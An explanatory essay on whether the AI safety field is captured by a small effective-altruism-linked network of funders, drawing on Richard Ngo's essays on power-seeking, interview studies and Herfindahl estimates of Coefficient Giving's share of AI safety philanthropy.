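# Is AI safety controlled by a small network, and does building a broad coalition depend on the answer?

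## The network, the complaint and what capture means

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The field began with a small number of researchers and donors. Many had links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Critics say this history leaves a narrow group with too much influence over what the field studies and what governments hear about AI.

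The US Defense Department made the complaint in mid-September 2026, when it posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The post was part of a wider administration campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the argument behind the slogan, describing a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism that were pushing for regulation that could handicap the United States (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

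Within weeks, writers on the left attacked the same movement for other reasons. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thought its excesses were far worse than the doom-mongering Trump objected to. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Different critics therefore accuse the network of obstructing the AI industry and of serving the industry's owners.

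People inside effective altruism answer that nobody runs the movement. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. He told AFP, in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has received much more of the money for years. Both points may be right, but the complaint could still hold, because a movement without a leader can have very few large donors.

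### Who funded, founded and staffed what

The network is older than effective altruism. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. MIRI first aimed to speed up the development of AI more capable than people. In 2005, after its staff concluded that such AI might do enormous harm, even cause human extinction, it turned to preventing that harm. The rationalists, a community that tries to reason better and often expresses beliefs as numbers, formed around Yudkowsky's essays and the website LessWrong. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute to study existential risks, which are risks that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Only a minority at either institute had a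 background in technical AI research, but people at the two institutes wrote most of the influential early texts.

Ties to industry go back almost as far. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

Effective altruism started with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Malaria and farm animals were early causes. AI safety became a major one later, especially among "longtermists", who give great weight to the interests of future generations. The movement's membership is fairly uniform. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of respondents leaned left, 75% were white, 69% were men, and the average age was 32.

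The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it says it worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Other donors have become more important, giving over $100 million across all its causes in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025.

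Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is another long-standing donor. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks panels of advisers to recommend grants.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, which would give it a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and closer relations with leading researchers. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Five months later Open Philanthropy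 generally stopped publishing such disclosures and took down most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* lists the privacy of staff and grantees among the reasons.

People who shared Open Philanthropy's worries about AI criticized the grant immediately. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI's real gain was a public endorsement as a safety project. Later critics charged that the money had helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Campos and Schiff record the usual reply, that without the grant OpenAI would have raised money from others or slightly earlier, while the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more of a say in its approach. There is no way to check what would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy had itself listed, among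 its follow-up questions, whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

The Amodeis left OpenAI and started a rival, Anthropic, at the beginning of 2021. Anthropic (2021) announced a first large funding round of $124 million that Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, of $580 million, and Anthropic again listed Tallinn among the investors. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and works at the company. Scribner notes that neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist, and Dario Amodei now distances himself from the movement. Unlike friendships or grants, shares give their owner a financial interest in a company that AI safety groups want governments to regulate.

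Bankman-Fried also paid for the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic effort to improve the long-term future. When it launched in February 2022, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle distribute $1 billion. FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI and $34 million for effective altruism itself. Some of the money went to organisations close to the fund's own people. Fortune (2022) found that $15 million went to Longview, a grantmaker that listed the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and one of the fund's advisers, MacAskill, as advisers.

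FTX collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned in an open letter, quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), that the fund would be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. Bankman-Fried's later conviction for fraud hurt the movement's reputation. Campos and Schiff draw the more practical lesson that a field that depends on few donors takes on whatever risks those donors carry.

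### What capture means

The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire the regulation they live under and benefit from it. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea became associated with him. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article.

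Later scholars narrowed the idea. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They define capture as regulation that moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Engstrom (2013) adds that anyone claiming capture must say what the public interest is and closely examine what would have happened otherwise. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes a legislature has passed as the yardstick.

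Carpenter and Moss give an example of insufficient evidence for capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. It shows only that Olney, who had a stake in the matter, predicted they would. Showing capture would require the commission's decisions, a pattern in them that favoured railroads against the purpose of the law, and signs that the railroads had caused it.

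This definition fits AI safety awkwardly. Foundations and research groups are not a regulated industry, and the Trump administration objects that they want more regulation. The definition fits better when someone with a stake in an AI company also funds people who write or advise on the rules. Even then, a critic has to find a rule that changed in the company's favour and connect the money to that change.

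Capture of a field by its funders is a looser idea, and probably closer to what most critics mean. It means that researchers and advocates work on what donors believe in and avoid what would displease them. Sharing a donor connects two organisations but is not in itself evidence of control. Agreement between a donor and a grantee is only weak evidence, because donors pick people who already agree with them. Better evidence would be a research agenda that changed after a grant arrived, a project dropped after a funder objected, or a critic who lost support while comparable colleagues kept theirs. Campos and Schiff suggest that close ties to AI companies may make the field's core organisations less willing to fund work hostile to those companies. They present this as a potential conflict of interest and do not document a case.

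Selection can also narrow a field without anyone changing their mind. If one funder supports most of the newcomers and prefers those who share its outlook, the field will lean toward that outlook after ten years, even if every grantee says what they think. Interviews with grantees would not reveal this, since all of them could truthfully deny being pressured. The evidence would have to come from rejected applicants and from what happened to their ideas.

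A group can also capture a field or an institution without paying anyone, through a shared way of thinking. People tend to take on the views of those they admire or see every day. James Kwak, in a volume edited by Carpenter and Moss, calls this "cultural capture" and applies the idea to finance and the crisis of 2007–2009. The corresponding charge against AI safety is that the field is a "near-monoculture", a phrase Campos and Schiff take from other critics. The Future Fund's open call for applications offers a small piece of evidence. The call was aimed partly at founders from neighbouring circles and drew over 1,700 applications, but most of those that interested the staff came from people already working in the fund's areas or from the EA community. That could mean the staff recognised merit only when it was expressed in familiar terms, or that few outsiders had yet thought about the problems.

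Consensus alone would not establish cultural capture either, because people may agree for good reasons. Better evidence would be objections that insiders ignored until an insider repeated them, or questions where the community's view differs from that of equally informed outsiders and its members cannot say why. One piece of evidence against capture is that members disagree sharply about whether OpenAI and Anthropic have made the world safer or more dangerous, and about whether development should stop until someone solves the technical problem.

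In all three senses, capture comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter conclude that it is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", so a funder might dominate one line of research and have little influence on another.

Perceived capture is the belief that a narrow group controls an institution or a field, whether or not it does. The belief itself has effects. Carpenter and Moss argue that the widespread belief that special interests run regulation weakens public trust in government. Grant records and board seats are evidence about actual capture, while polls, legislators' stated reasons and the choices of possible allies are evidence about perceived capture. A critic's article shows that the critic holds the belief, but it is weak evidence of how many others do.

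### Concentration, effect and cost

The complaint runs together three questions that need separate answers in any particular case.

1. Is there concentration? How much of the money, staff or advice came from the network, and what other sources were available?
2. Did it change decisions? Would the grant, the appointment, the test or the law have come out differently without it?
3. Did the perception cost allies or votes? Did anyone withhold support because they believed the network was in control?

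A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second. With the OpenAI grant, for example, the money, the board seat and the household are on record, but the effect on OpenAI is still disputed. The third question is independent of the other two.

That independence matters to anyone trying to build a coalition, meaning groups with different main concerns that act together on a shared demand. If the belief in capture is false but a union or a church group holds it and stays away, the organisers still have to respond, perhaps by publishing their donors or letting someone else lead. If the belief is true but the union joins anyway because it wants the same bill for its own reasons, the concentration hasn't hurt the coalition, though it may still be harming the research. If the belief is true and keeps groups away, better publicity is unlikely to be enough, and the remedy (new donors,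 independent boards, different staff) may take years. If it is false and few people hold it, a loud rebuttal could spread it.

The answer to the third question, like the second, depends on what would have happened otherwise. Some opponents would oppose AI regulation no matter who funded its advocates. The Trump administration's stated objection is that the safety agenda would let China get ahead, and changing the donors would not address that. Alliances can also fail for other reasons. Campos and Schiff find that the AI safety community has largely failed to form coalitions with researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as bias and loss of privacy and look like natural allies. They trace the rift to a disagreement over which harms matter most, and say that resentment about attention and funding then deepened it. Attributing that failure to perceived capture would require showing that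 the two groups would have worked together despite this disagreement if not for suspicion of the donors.

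## Richard Ngo's argument that the AI safety community seeks power and provokes resistance

Richard Ngo had worked on safety at DeepMind and was employed at OpenAI in July 2024, when he posted *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* on forums used by AI safety researchers and effective altruists. The essay argues that the AI safety community gathers power to an unusual degree, that the rest of the world resists this whatever the community's motives, and that the stakes rise as AI becomes more important (Ngo, 2024). Ngo later resigned from OpenAI's governance team and became an independent researcher, according to Manifold, a podcast that interviewed him.

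### Three claims about power

Ngo calls a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. The definition doesn't depend on motives, which outsiders can't easily check. To them, someone raising money to prevent a catastrophe looks much the same as someone raising it out of ambition. Ngo's six examples from AI safety are raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control how AI systems get their values, favoring people who worry about AI risk when hiring and making grants, keeping research and AI models from public release, and recruiting students, some still in high school.

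Ngo admits that any group that gets things done seeks some power. His first claim is that AI safety does so more than most other advocacy groups, and he gives three reasons. Its members tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and so have an obvious reason to want power. They also feel unusual urgency and responsibility, because many expect the rest of the world to act too late and think somebody needs a central plan. And the community concentrates on elites who share its motivations, partly because it is young, partly because the risks are abstract, and partly because of the kind of people who founded it.

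These reasons make a difference plausible, but Ngo did not measure one. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether he was sure that the Sierra Club or the Mont Pelerin Society, a network of free-market thinkers, sought power any less than the AI safety community. Ngo replied that of course he wasn't sure, and that movements differ in too many ways to compare easily. He also added rapid growth to his reasons.

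The second claim is that the world has strong defences against anyone who appears to be gathering power. People often ignore the arguments for a policy and look at who would end up stronger. Ngo thinks this is a useful habit, since the arguments are often excuses thought up afterwards. Ngo lists five kinds of backlash against AI safety:

- public criticism of decisions to withhold AI models
- public criticism of billionaire philanthropy
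- journalism that treats the field as a conspiracy
- researchers in AI ethics asking whose values AI systems will follow
- an accelerationist movement that formed around open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

Ngo thinks the reputational damage from backlash adds up and encourages a tribal attitude that makes it harder to find out what is true. He still does not recommend always avoiding backlash, because avoiding bad publicity can do more damage than the publicity itself.

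His third claim is that the results of seeking power will become more extreme in both directions. People who took advanced AI seriously early can turn money and connections into much more power later. They have faced little competition so far, because few others believed control over AI was worth fighting for. Once that changes, they will compete with people who are extremely good at winning such fights.

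The second claim, that the appearance of power-seeking turns people into opponents, matters most for building a coalition. Ngo's list shows that the hostility exists, but not whether it comes from distrust of the people or dislike of what they proposed.

### The remedies, and how Ngo changed them

Ngo recommends paying more attention to legitimacy. Work that informs the public or creates safeguards against concentrated power is less likely to look like a bid for power. He also recommends giving more weight to competence. As the risks become less speculative, more officials will take them seriously anyway, so it matters less whether a decision-maker is worried today and more whether they can cope with a confusing emergency. Giving more weight to competence would mean giving up some of the preference for like-minded people that Ngo includes in his list of examples.

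After publication, Ngo added a third remedy, which he thought might be the most important. He wanted people to stop believing it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Someone with that belief sees disagreement as a threat to their plan and tries to control the people who disagree. Those people resist, which makes the person more worried and more controlling. Ngo would rather people made contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates. He expected more and more people to become worried enough to "join our coalition" as AI improved.

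In a talk later that year, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) was less hopeful about a single coalition. He still predicted that almost everyone would come to worry about AI, but expected them to worry about opposite things. Some people fear that AI will let small groups do enormous damage, for example with biological weapons, and want central control. Others fear that a few companies or officials will control AI and want it spread widely, so rules that reassure the first group alarm them. Ngo associated central control with Democrats and decentralisation with Republicans. He said he leaned toward decentralisation, and called for rules with strong checks and balances, as in a constitution.

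In 2024 Ngo warned mostly about resistance from outside the movement, but in the talk he warned that the movement might get its way and be wrong. It makes sense for a funder to back many long-shot start-ups in the hope of a few huge successes, because a start-up that fails does limited harm, but a movement that shapes national regulation can do as much harm as good. Ngo's cautionary example was environmentalism, which he blamed for blocking nuclear power and so making climate change worse, though he told his audience to discount his more provocative claims somewhat. He concluded that people working at this scale need good character above all, because politics has few clear rules to follow.

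Readers criticized both halves. One replied that people need more than virtue to know what to do. Another pointed out that the American left has also long feared concentrated corporate power, as its enthusiasm for antitrust law shows, so the two camps may not line up with the two parties. If that reader is right, a coalition against concentrated control of AI could draw on both parties.

Ngo's objection to power had narrowed by August 2026. In the second post of the series *What just happened* (2026), he wrote that he had nothing against people who care about safety becoming powerful, unless they did so under false pretences or without the integrity to match. His main evidence was that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had justified their work as safety research while helping to build much more capable systems, and that almost nobody in the community had challenged them. He now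 trusts those who have given up money or prestige, or who criticised the powerful when few others would.

### How prestige could narrow a field without a plot

A funder's choices can narrow a field without any pressure on grantees, and Ngo's point about jobs and grants suggests that prestige among researchers can do the same. Someone with more applicants than time will favour people whom they or their friends already trust. New recruits take up the questions their mentors think are promising, and students choose topics that they see leading to jobs. A researcher who thinks a popular topic is a dead end can say so, but may lose a recommendation they need for their next job.

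There is some reported evidence for each step. On hiring, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team. He found it much easier to take people he already knew, because he first had to vet strangers from the internet. Similarly, applicants for membership of the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, have to win significant trust from existing members, and the moderators say that doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. Transformer discloses that its own primary funder is Coefficient Giving.

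The usual example of copying is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how an AI model produces its answers by examining its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models in universities, noted that students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. But researchers might also have independently decided that the subject looked good. The fashion also proved reversible within a few years, so the field is not completely closed. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of this work, and *Have we already lost*, an essay from April 2026, judged that the ambitious version had not produced major results.

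The evidence that dissenters lose access is weaker. The most convincing piece comes from Ngo himself. While preparing his 2026 series, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and discovered that he had voted it down as strongly as the site allowed. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. This is one person's memory of one vote, but it is easier to believe because it reflects badly on him.

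Ngo's other example is weaker. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says that Resolution, a research organisation, offered him a job in 2026 and then withdrew the offer because of his public political opinions. By his account, one of its leaders worried that his posts on X would put off academics new to the field. The dispute was about his politics, including a reading course that covered race, and had little to do with unpopular views about AI safety. Resolution also seems to have been worried about how it looked to outsiders, which is almost the opposite of a clique protecting its doctrine.

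A commenter on the August post described a less visible penalty, which their research group faced after deciding in early 2023 not to pursue several ideas for making language models more capable. The group got no credit for holding back and had trouble keeping staff and finding money. The commenter also observed that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for leaving OpenAI on principle, had an audience partly because he had worked there. Somebody who had refused to join would have been harder to notice. If that is generally true, a field that relies on prestige overlooks the people Ngo most wants it to trust.

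### Prestige borrowed from outside

In the first post of the 2026 series, *What just happened*, Ngo applied the argument to Open Philanthropy's early grants, where the prestige came from universities and industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, first heard the case for AI risk from MIRI in 2007 and set it aside for years. He later recalled that the most important fact about MIRI for him had been its lack of "impressive endorsements from people with relevant-seeming expertise". He changed his mind after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) won over some prominent people.

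Ngo argues that funding then followed reputation. MIRI's first grant, in 2016, was $500,000. A Berkeley centre under Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist, received about ten times that around the same time. In 2017 MIRI got $3.75 million, university groups got almost $10 million, and OpenAI got its $30 million. MIRI became a small part of the field it had founded, and its speciality, agent foundations, shrank with it. Agent foundations looks for a mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act.

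The sums alone don't prove much. A funder could have given MIRI less because it thought the research was worse, or because a small institute could use less money. The reasons staff gave at the time are better evidence. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would do little to attract new people. Ngo replies that most of those researchers did not yet take the risk seriously, so the funder was deferring to the people it hoped to persuade.

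Wei Dai, an early contributor to LessWrong, objected to Ngo's preferred alternative. He said that MIRI itself had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that more money in 2016 would have funded the attempt. Ngo asked for proof that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai pointed to statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former employee's recollection. Ngo acknowledges that he now works on agent foundations, although he dismissed the subject for his first five years in the field.

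Transformer and Ngo therefore make nearly opposite complaints. Transformer says the field ignored academia, while Ngo says its main funder deferred to academia too much. Both could be right, since people in the field can hire their friends while its largest donor looks for famous names. But the two complaints call for different solutions. Bringing in more professors would widen the circle of people the field trusts, but Ngo would expect it to marginalize unfashionable ideas even more.

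### What interviews and an outside study found

Ngo's examples come mostly from his own career, but *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) draws on a wider group. In early 2024, Euan McLean asked 17 experts a standard list of questions, including what big mistakes, if any, the AI safety community had made or was making. Nine mentioned too much reliance on abstract theoretical arguments, and eight mentioned insularity. Four said that people in the movement did not think enough for themselves, and some worried about deference to a few leading figures. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

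The eight who called the field insular meant different things by it. Two meant its poor relations with AI ethics, two its distance from universities, two its neglect of other disciplines, and two its off-putting jargon. Ajeya Cotra thought some groups were too secretive about their results. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and that some rationalists wanted to work with people who thought as they did. So McLean's count is better evidence of a general complaint about closedness than of any one explanation for it.

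The interviews support only limited conclusions. McLean asked about mistakes, which prompts people to name some. The interviews were loosely structured and covered different ground, so eight is a minimum, and the other nine may also have agreed. McLean found no consensus and warned that the findings were a personal interpretation of answers from a sample not meant to be representative. Ngo was also one of the 17 interviewees and told McLean that the field was too power-seeking, so the interviews are not fully independent of his essay.

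A commenter on the series introduction, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk*, objected that the interviewees were culturally and intellectually close to Open Philanthropy. That makes the finding more striking in one respect, because many of them thought the system was too closed even though it had served them well. It also means that we can learn little from the interviews about people who failed to get in.

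Ahmed and colleagues (2024), researchers outside the field, studied the same habits in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined the field's "epistemic culture", meaning its shared practices for producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, in which recruiting members and producing research reinforce each other. They looked at four places where this happens, including online forums and prize competitions. A prize, for example, can attract newcomers and show them which questions the community considers important.

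This fits the prestige mechanism well, but it would fit many healthy disciplines too. Economists and physicists also train newcomers, reward certain questions and read the same journals. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe AI safety in detail and did not examine neighbouring communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or mainstream machine learning. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about AI and power. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, made a similar charge against mainstream computer science. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes them as saying that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what can be said in the field's publications.

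### Replies to Ngo

Several LessWrong readers first asked about Ngo's employer, OpenAI. The company was trying to build what it hoped would be the most powerful technology in history, and much of what Ngo called power-seeking was an attempt to restrain companies like it. One reader compared him to a tobacco company employee advising anti-smoking campaigners. Such a person may give good advice, but should say where they work. Ngo added a disclosure and said he had concentrated on AI safety because everyone already expects companies to seek power. The critics were right to want the disclosure. Ngo's employer is irrelevant to whether his claims are true, but it matters when judging his remedies, because an AI company stands to gain if its critics become more accommodating.

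Others said that the "community" he described did not exist, since it would have to include independent academics such as Yoshua Bengio as well as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Lightcone's defenders noted that it could not receive Open Philanthropy's money. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian who insists on having nothing to do with the Baptists. Although the differences are real to insiders, an outsider sees churches that share members and often want the same laws. He agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking groups in the movement. He suggested judging such cases by how fiercely the factions fight and how many policies they share.

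That test is reasonable, and it can give different answers for different purposes. Two groups that disagree about whether to work at Anthropic might still support the same bill. Some factions may also be moving closer together. *Have we already lost* estimates that most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, now works at Anthropic. Ngo has called the company the implicit centre of effective altruism, though he said he had not tried to check a similar estimate of where the talent was.

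Readers also disagreed over whether power-seeking causes backlash at all. One noted that the Gates Foundation has enormous wealth, lobbies governments and influences technology, so the world evidently tolerates some kinds of power. Another thought that environmentalists were bound to meet resistance because they wanted polluters to pay for the damage they caused. Both examples suggest that backlash depends heavily on whom a movement wants to restrict.

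Ngo made his argument most specifically about effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. He thought safety advocates' hostility to open-source AI was perhaps the single biggest reason e/acc grew from a collection of anonymous accounts into an organised political force. He warned that this might lead to a White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. His critics answered that people who want maximum speed will fight anyone who wants to slow down, however politely they are asked. Ngo replied that people can hold a grievance for years before someone gives them an enemy to organise against, and that he had met principled libertarians who moved toward e/acc because of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

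Those libertarians are the kind of evidence that would support his second claim. But his account of them comes from private conversations, and they were objecting to a bill. They might have objected to the same bill even if its sponsor had no connection to the network.

Some critics accepted most of the diagnosis but wanted the opposite remedy. *Pragmatisation*, a reply to the 2026 series, argues that better norms will achieve little in a field that has been naive about politics. It proposes that some people keep doing research while others deal with investors, insurers and legislators, because even a flawed regulator has more effect than a blog post that follows good norms. Ngo would presumably answer that this is how people talk themselves into seeking power. But the companies that AI safety advocates worry about will still exist if the advocates stay out of politics.

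The most serious challenge to the 2024 essay came from a later reviewer on LessWrong, who gave it a score of zero. The reviewer did not dispute Ngo's facts, but thought he was wrong to believe that AI safety could have become a prominent political issue in the United States without becoming a partisan one. In the reviewer's view, Americans have sorted themselves into two hostile camps, and the electoral system gives politicians little reason to cross between them. Without something like proportional representation, any issue that attracts enough attention will polarise. Advocates need public attention to pass laws, but that attention also makes the laws harder to pass.

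The review gives no data for its argument, which also would not explain why the administration targeted effective altruism in particular in 2026. Ngo's first remedy, informing the public, may make AI safety look less like a project of insiders, but it also makes the issue more prominent. If the reviewer is right, the more it informs the public, the more partisan the issue will become.

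## One funder's share of AI safety money

Richard Ngo's list of the ways AI safety gathers power starts with raising a lot of money, which is the easiest to measure. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), and invited other donors to correct its blind spots. It gave no percentage, but outside counts put its share between about half and nearly three-quarters, depending on the year and what they include.

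### Who counted what

The most detailed count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform where donors fund projects publicly. It covers 13 funders. Those with figures for 2025 gave about $566 million that year, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, moved $60 million, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to give $1 billion in 2026, or 54% of a total of about $1.85 billion.

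These figures are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder can grant it to another, which then passes it on. Coefficient Giving's $409 million combines $324 million of grants listed by its AI fund with $85 million listed by a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Leaving out the second fund would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 67%.

The public grants database, however, is incomplete. It lacks a $160 million grant to the research organisation Resolution, announced in July 2026. Coefficient Giving has said that in 2025 it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, which is more than the database shows for its whole AI fund. The 2026 figures are even less reliable because they mix grants already made with plans and guesses, and the $1 billion is an allocation for all catastrophic risks.

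By the count in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Coefficient Giving devoted nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and only about $150 million to global health. The resulting 58% is the share of one funder's grants that went to this category. It doesn't measure that funder's share of all AI safety money, which also depends on how much others gave.

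The grants database roughly supports Jacobin's $490 million figure. But the two relevant funds add up to $409 million, so some of that money probably went to other risks, such as pandemics. The $840 million total also looks too low, because Coefficient Giving's chief executive put the 2025 figure at over $1 billion. By those numbers, AI received about 40% of the budget, and any AI grants missing from the database would raise that share.

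The balance has since shifted toward health. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to the programmes that GiveWell recommends to $1 billion, and *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced further funding for the next two years. The 2026 commitment is about half of what Coefficient Giving was on track to give that year, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). AI safety can therefore get much more money from Coefficient Giving than before without taking a larger share of its budget.

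Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, has tried to add up how much donors linked to effective altruism have put into work on existential risk from AI. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks cited her work when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

Weiss-Blatt's totals depend heavily on what she includes. In a post on X, copied in *Test Information Space*, she said two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute's published grants for 2025 came to only $7 million, so it looks much larger in a count of money held than in a count of grants. Her October 2026 map reached $2.879 billion, of which $2.034 billion, or 71%, was Coefficient Giving's.

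### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Coefficient Giving accounts for 70.65% of the funding on Weiss-Blatt's map (2.034 ÷ 2.879), which adds about 4,990 to the index when squared. The other 29.35% adds almost nothing if it came from thousands of small donors and about 860 if it came from one, so the index is between roughly 4,990 and 5,850. The 13-funder list includes the other funders' names, so it gives a more exact index of about 5,400 for 2025 and 3,300 for 2026.

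| Count | Total | Coefficient Giving | Share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-funder list, 2025 | $566 million | $409 million | 72% | about 5,400 |
| 13-funder list, 2026 (expected) | $1.85 billion | $1 billion | 54% | about 3,300 |
| Weiss-Blatt's map, October 2026 | $2.879 billion | $2.034 billion | 71% | 4,990 to 5,850 |
| The same map with a hypothetical $2 billion more from others | $4.879 billion | $2.034 billion | 42% | 1,740 to 5,140 |

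Competition officials use the 1,800 line to spot mergers that could let sellers raise prices, but donors aren't sellers. The worry here is that a group Coefficient Giving turns down has few other funders to turn to. In 2025 all the other funders on the list together gave $157 million, slightly less than the one grant to Resolution.

The result also depends on what one counts as funding. Weiss-Blatt's map mixes past grants with transfers between organisations and projections of future giving. Including transfers can mean counting the same dollar twice, and projected donations may never arrive. The Navigation Fund, for example, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money seemed not to have materialised.

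The map also omits what companies and governments spend. AI companies employ many safety researchers, and other firms have begun to contribute. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing power it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If company and government spending added $2 billion to the map, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 42%. The index could drop just below 1,800 if all the rest of the money came from many small sources, but it would stay above 3,400 if one company or government supplied the whole $2 billion.

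Which funding to count depends on who needs the money. A university group that studies ways to make image recognition more reliable can apply to a research council or a company. A non-profit that wants to lobby for regulating AI companies can hardly ask those companies for money, and governments seldom fund people to lobby them. Nearly all the money available to that non-profit comes from philanthropy, so the higher figures for the funder's share are the relevant ones.

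### Whether one funder narrows the research

Some of the best evidence that concentrated funding has affected safety research comes from Coefficient Giving. It admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI models made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was "now playing catch-up". It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), founded by JueYan Zhang in 2023, had paid for some of this work in the meantime. When one organisation supplies most of the money, its misjudgements can leave a line of research short of funds until it changes its mind.

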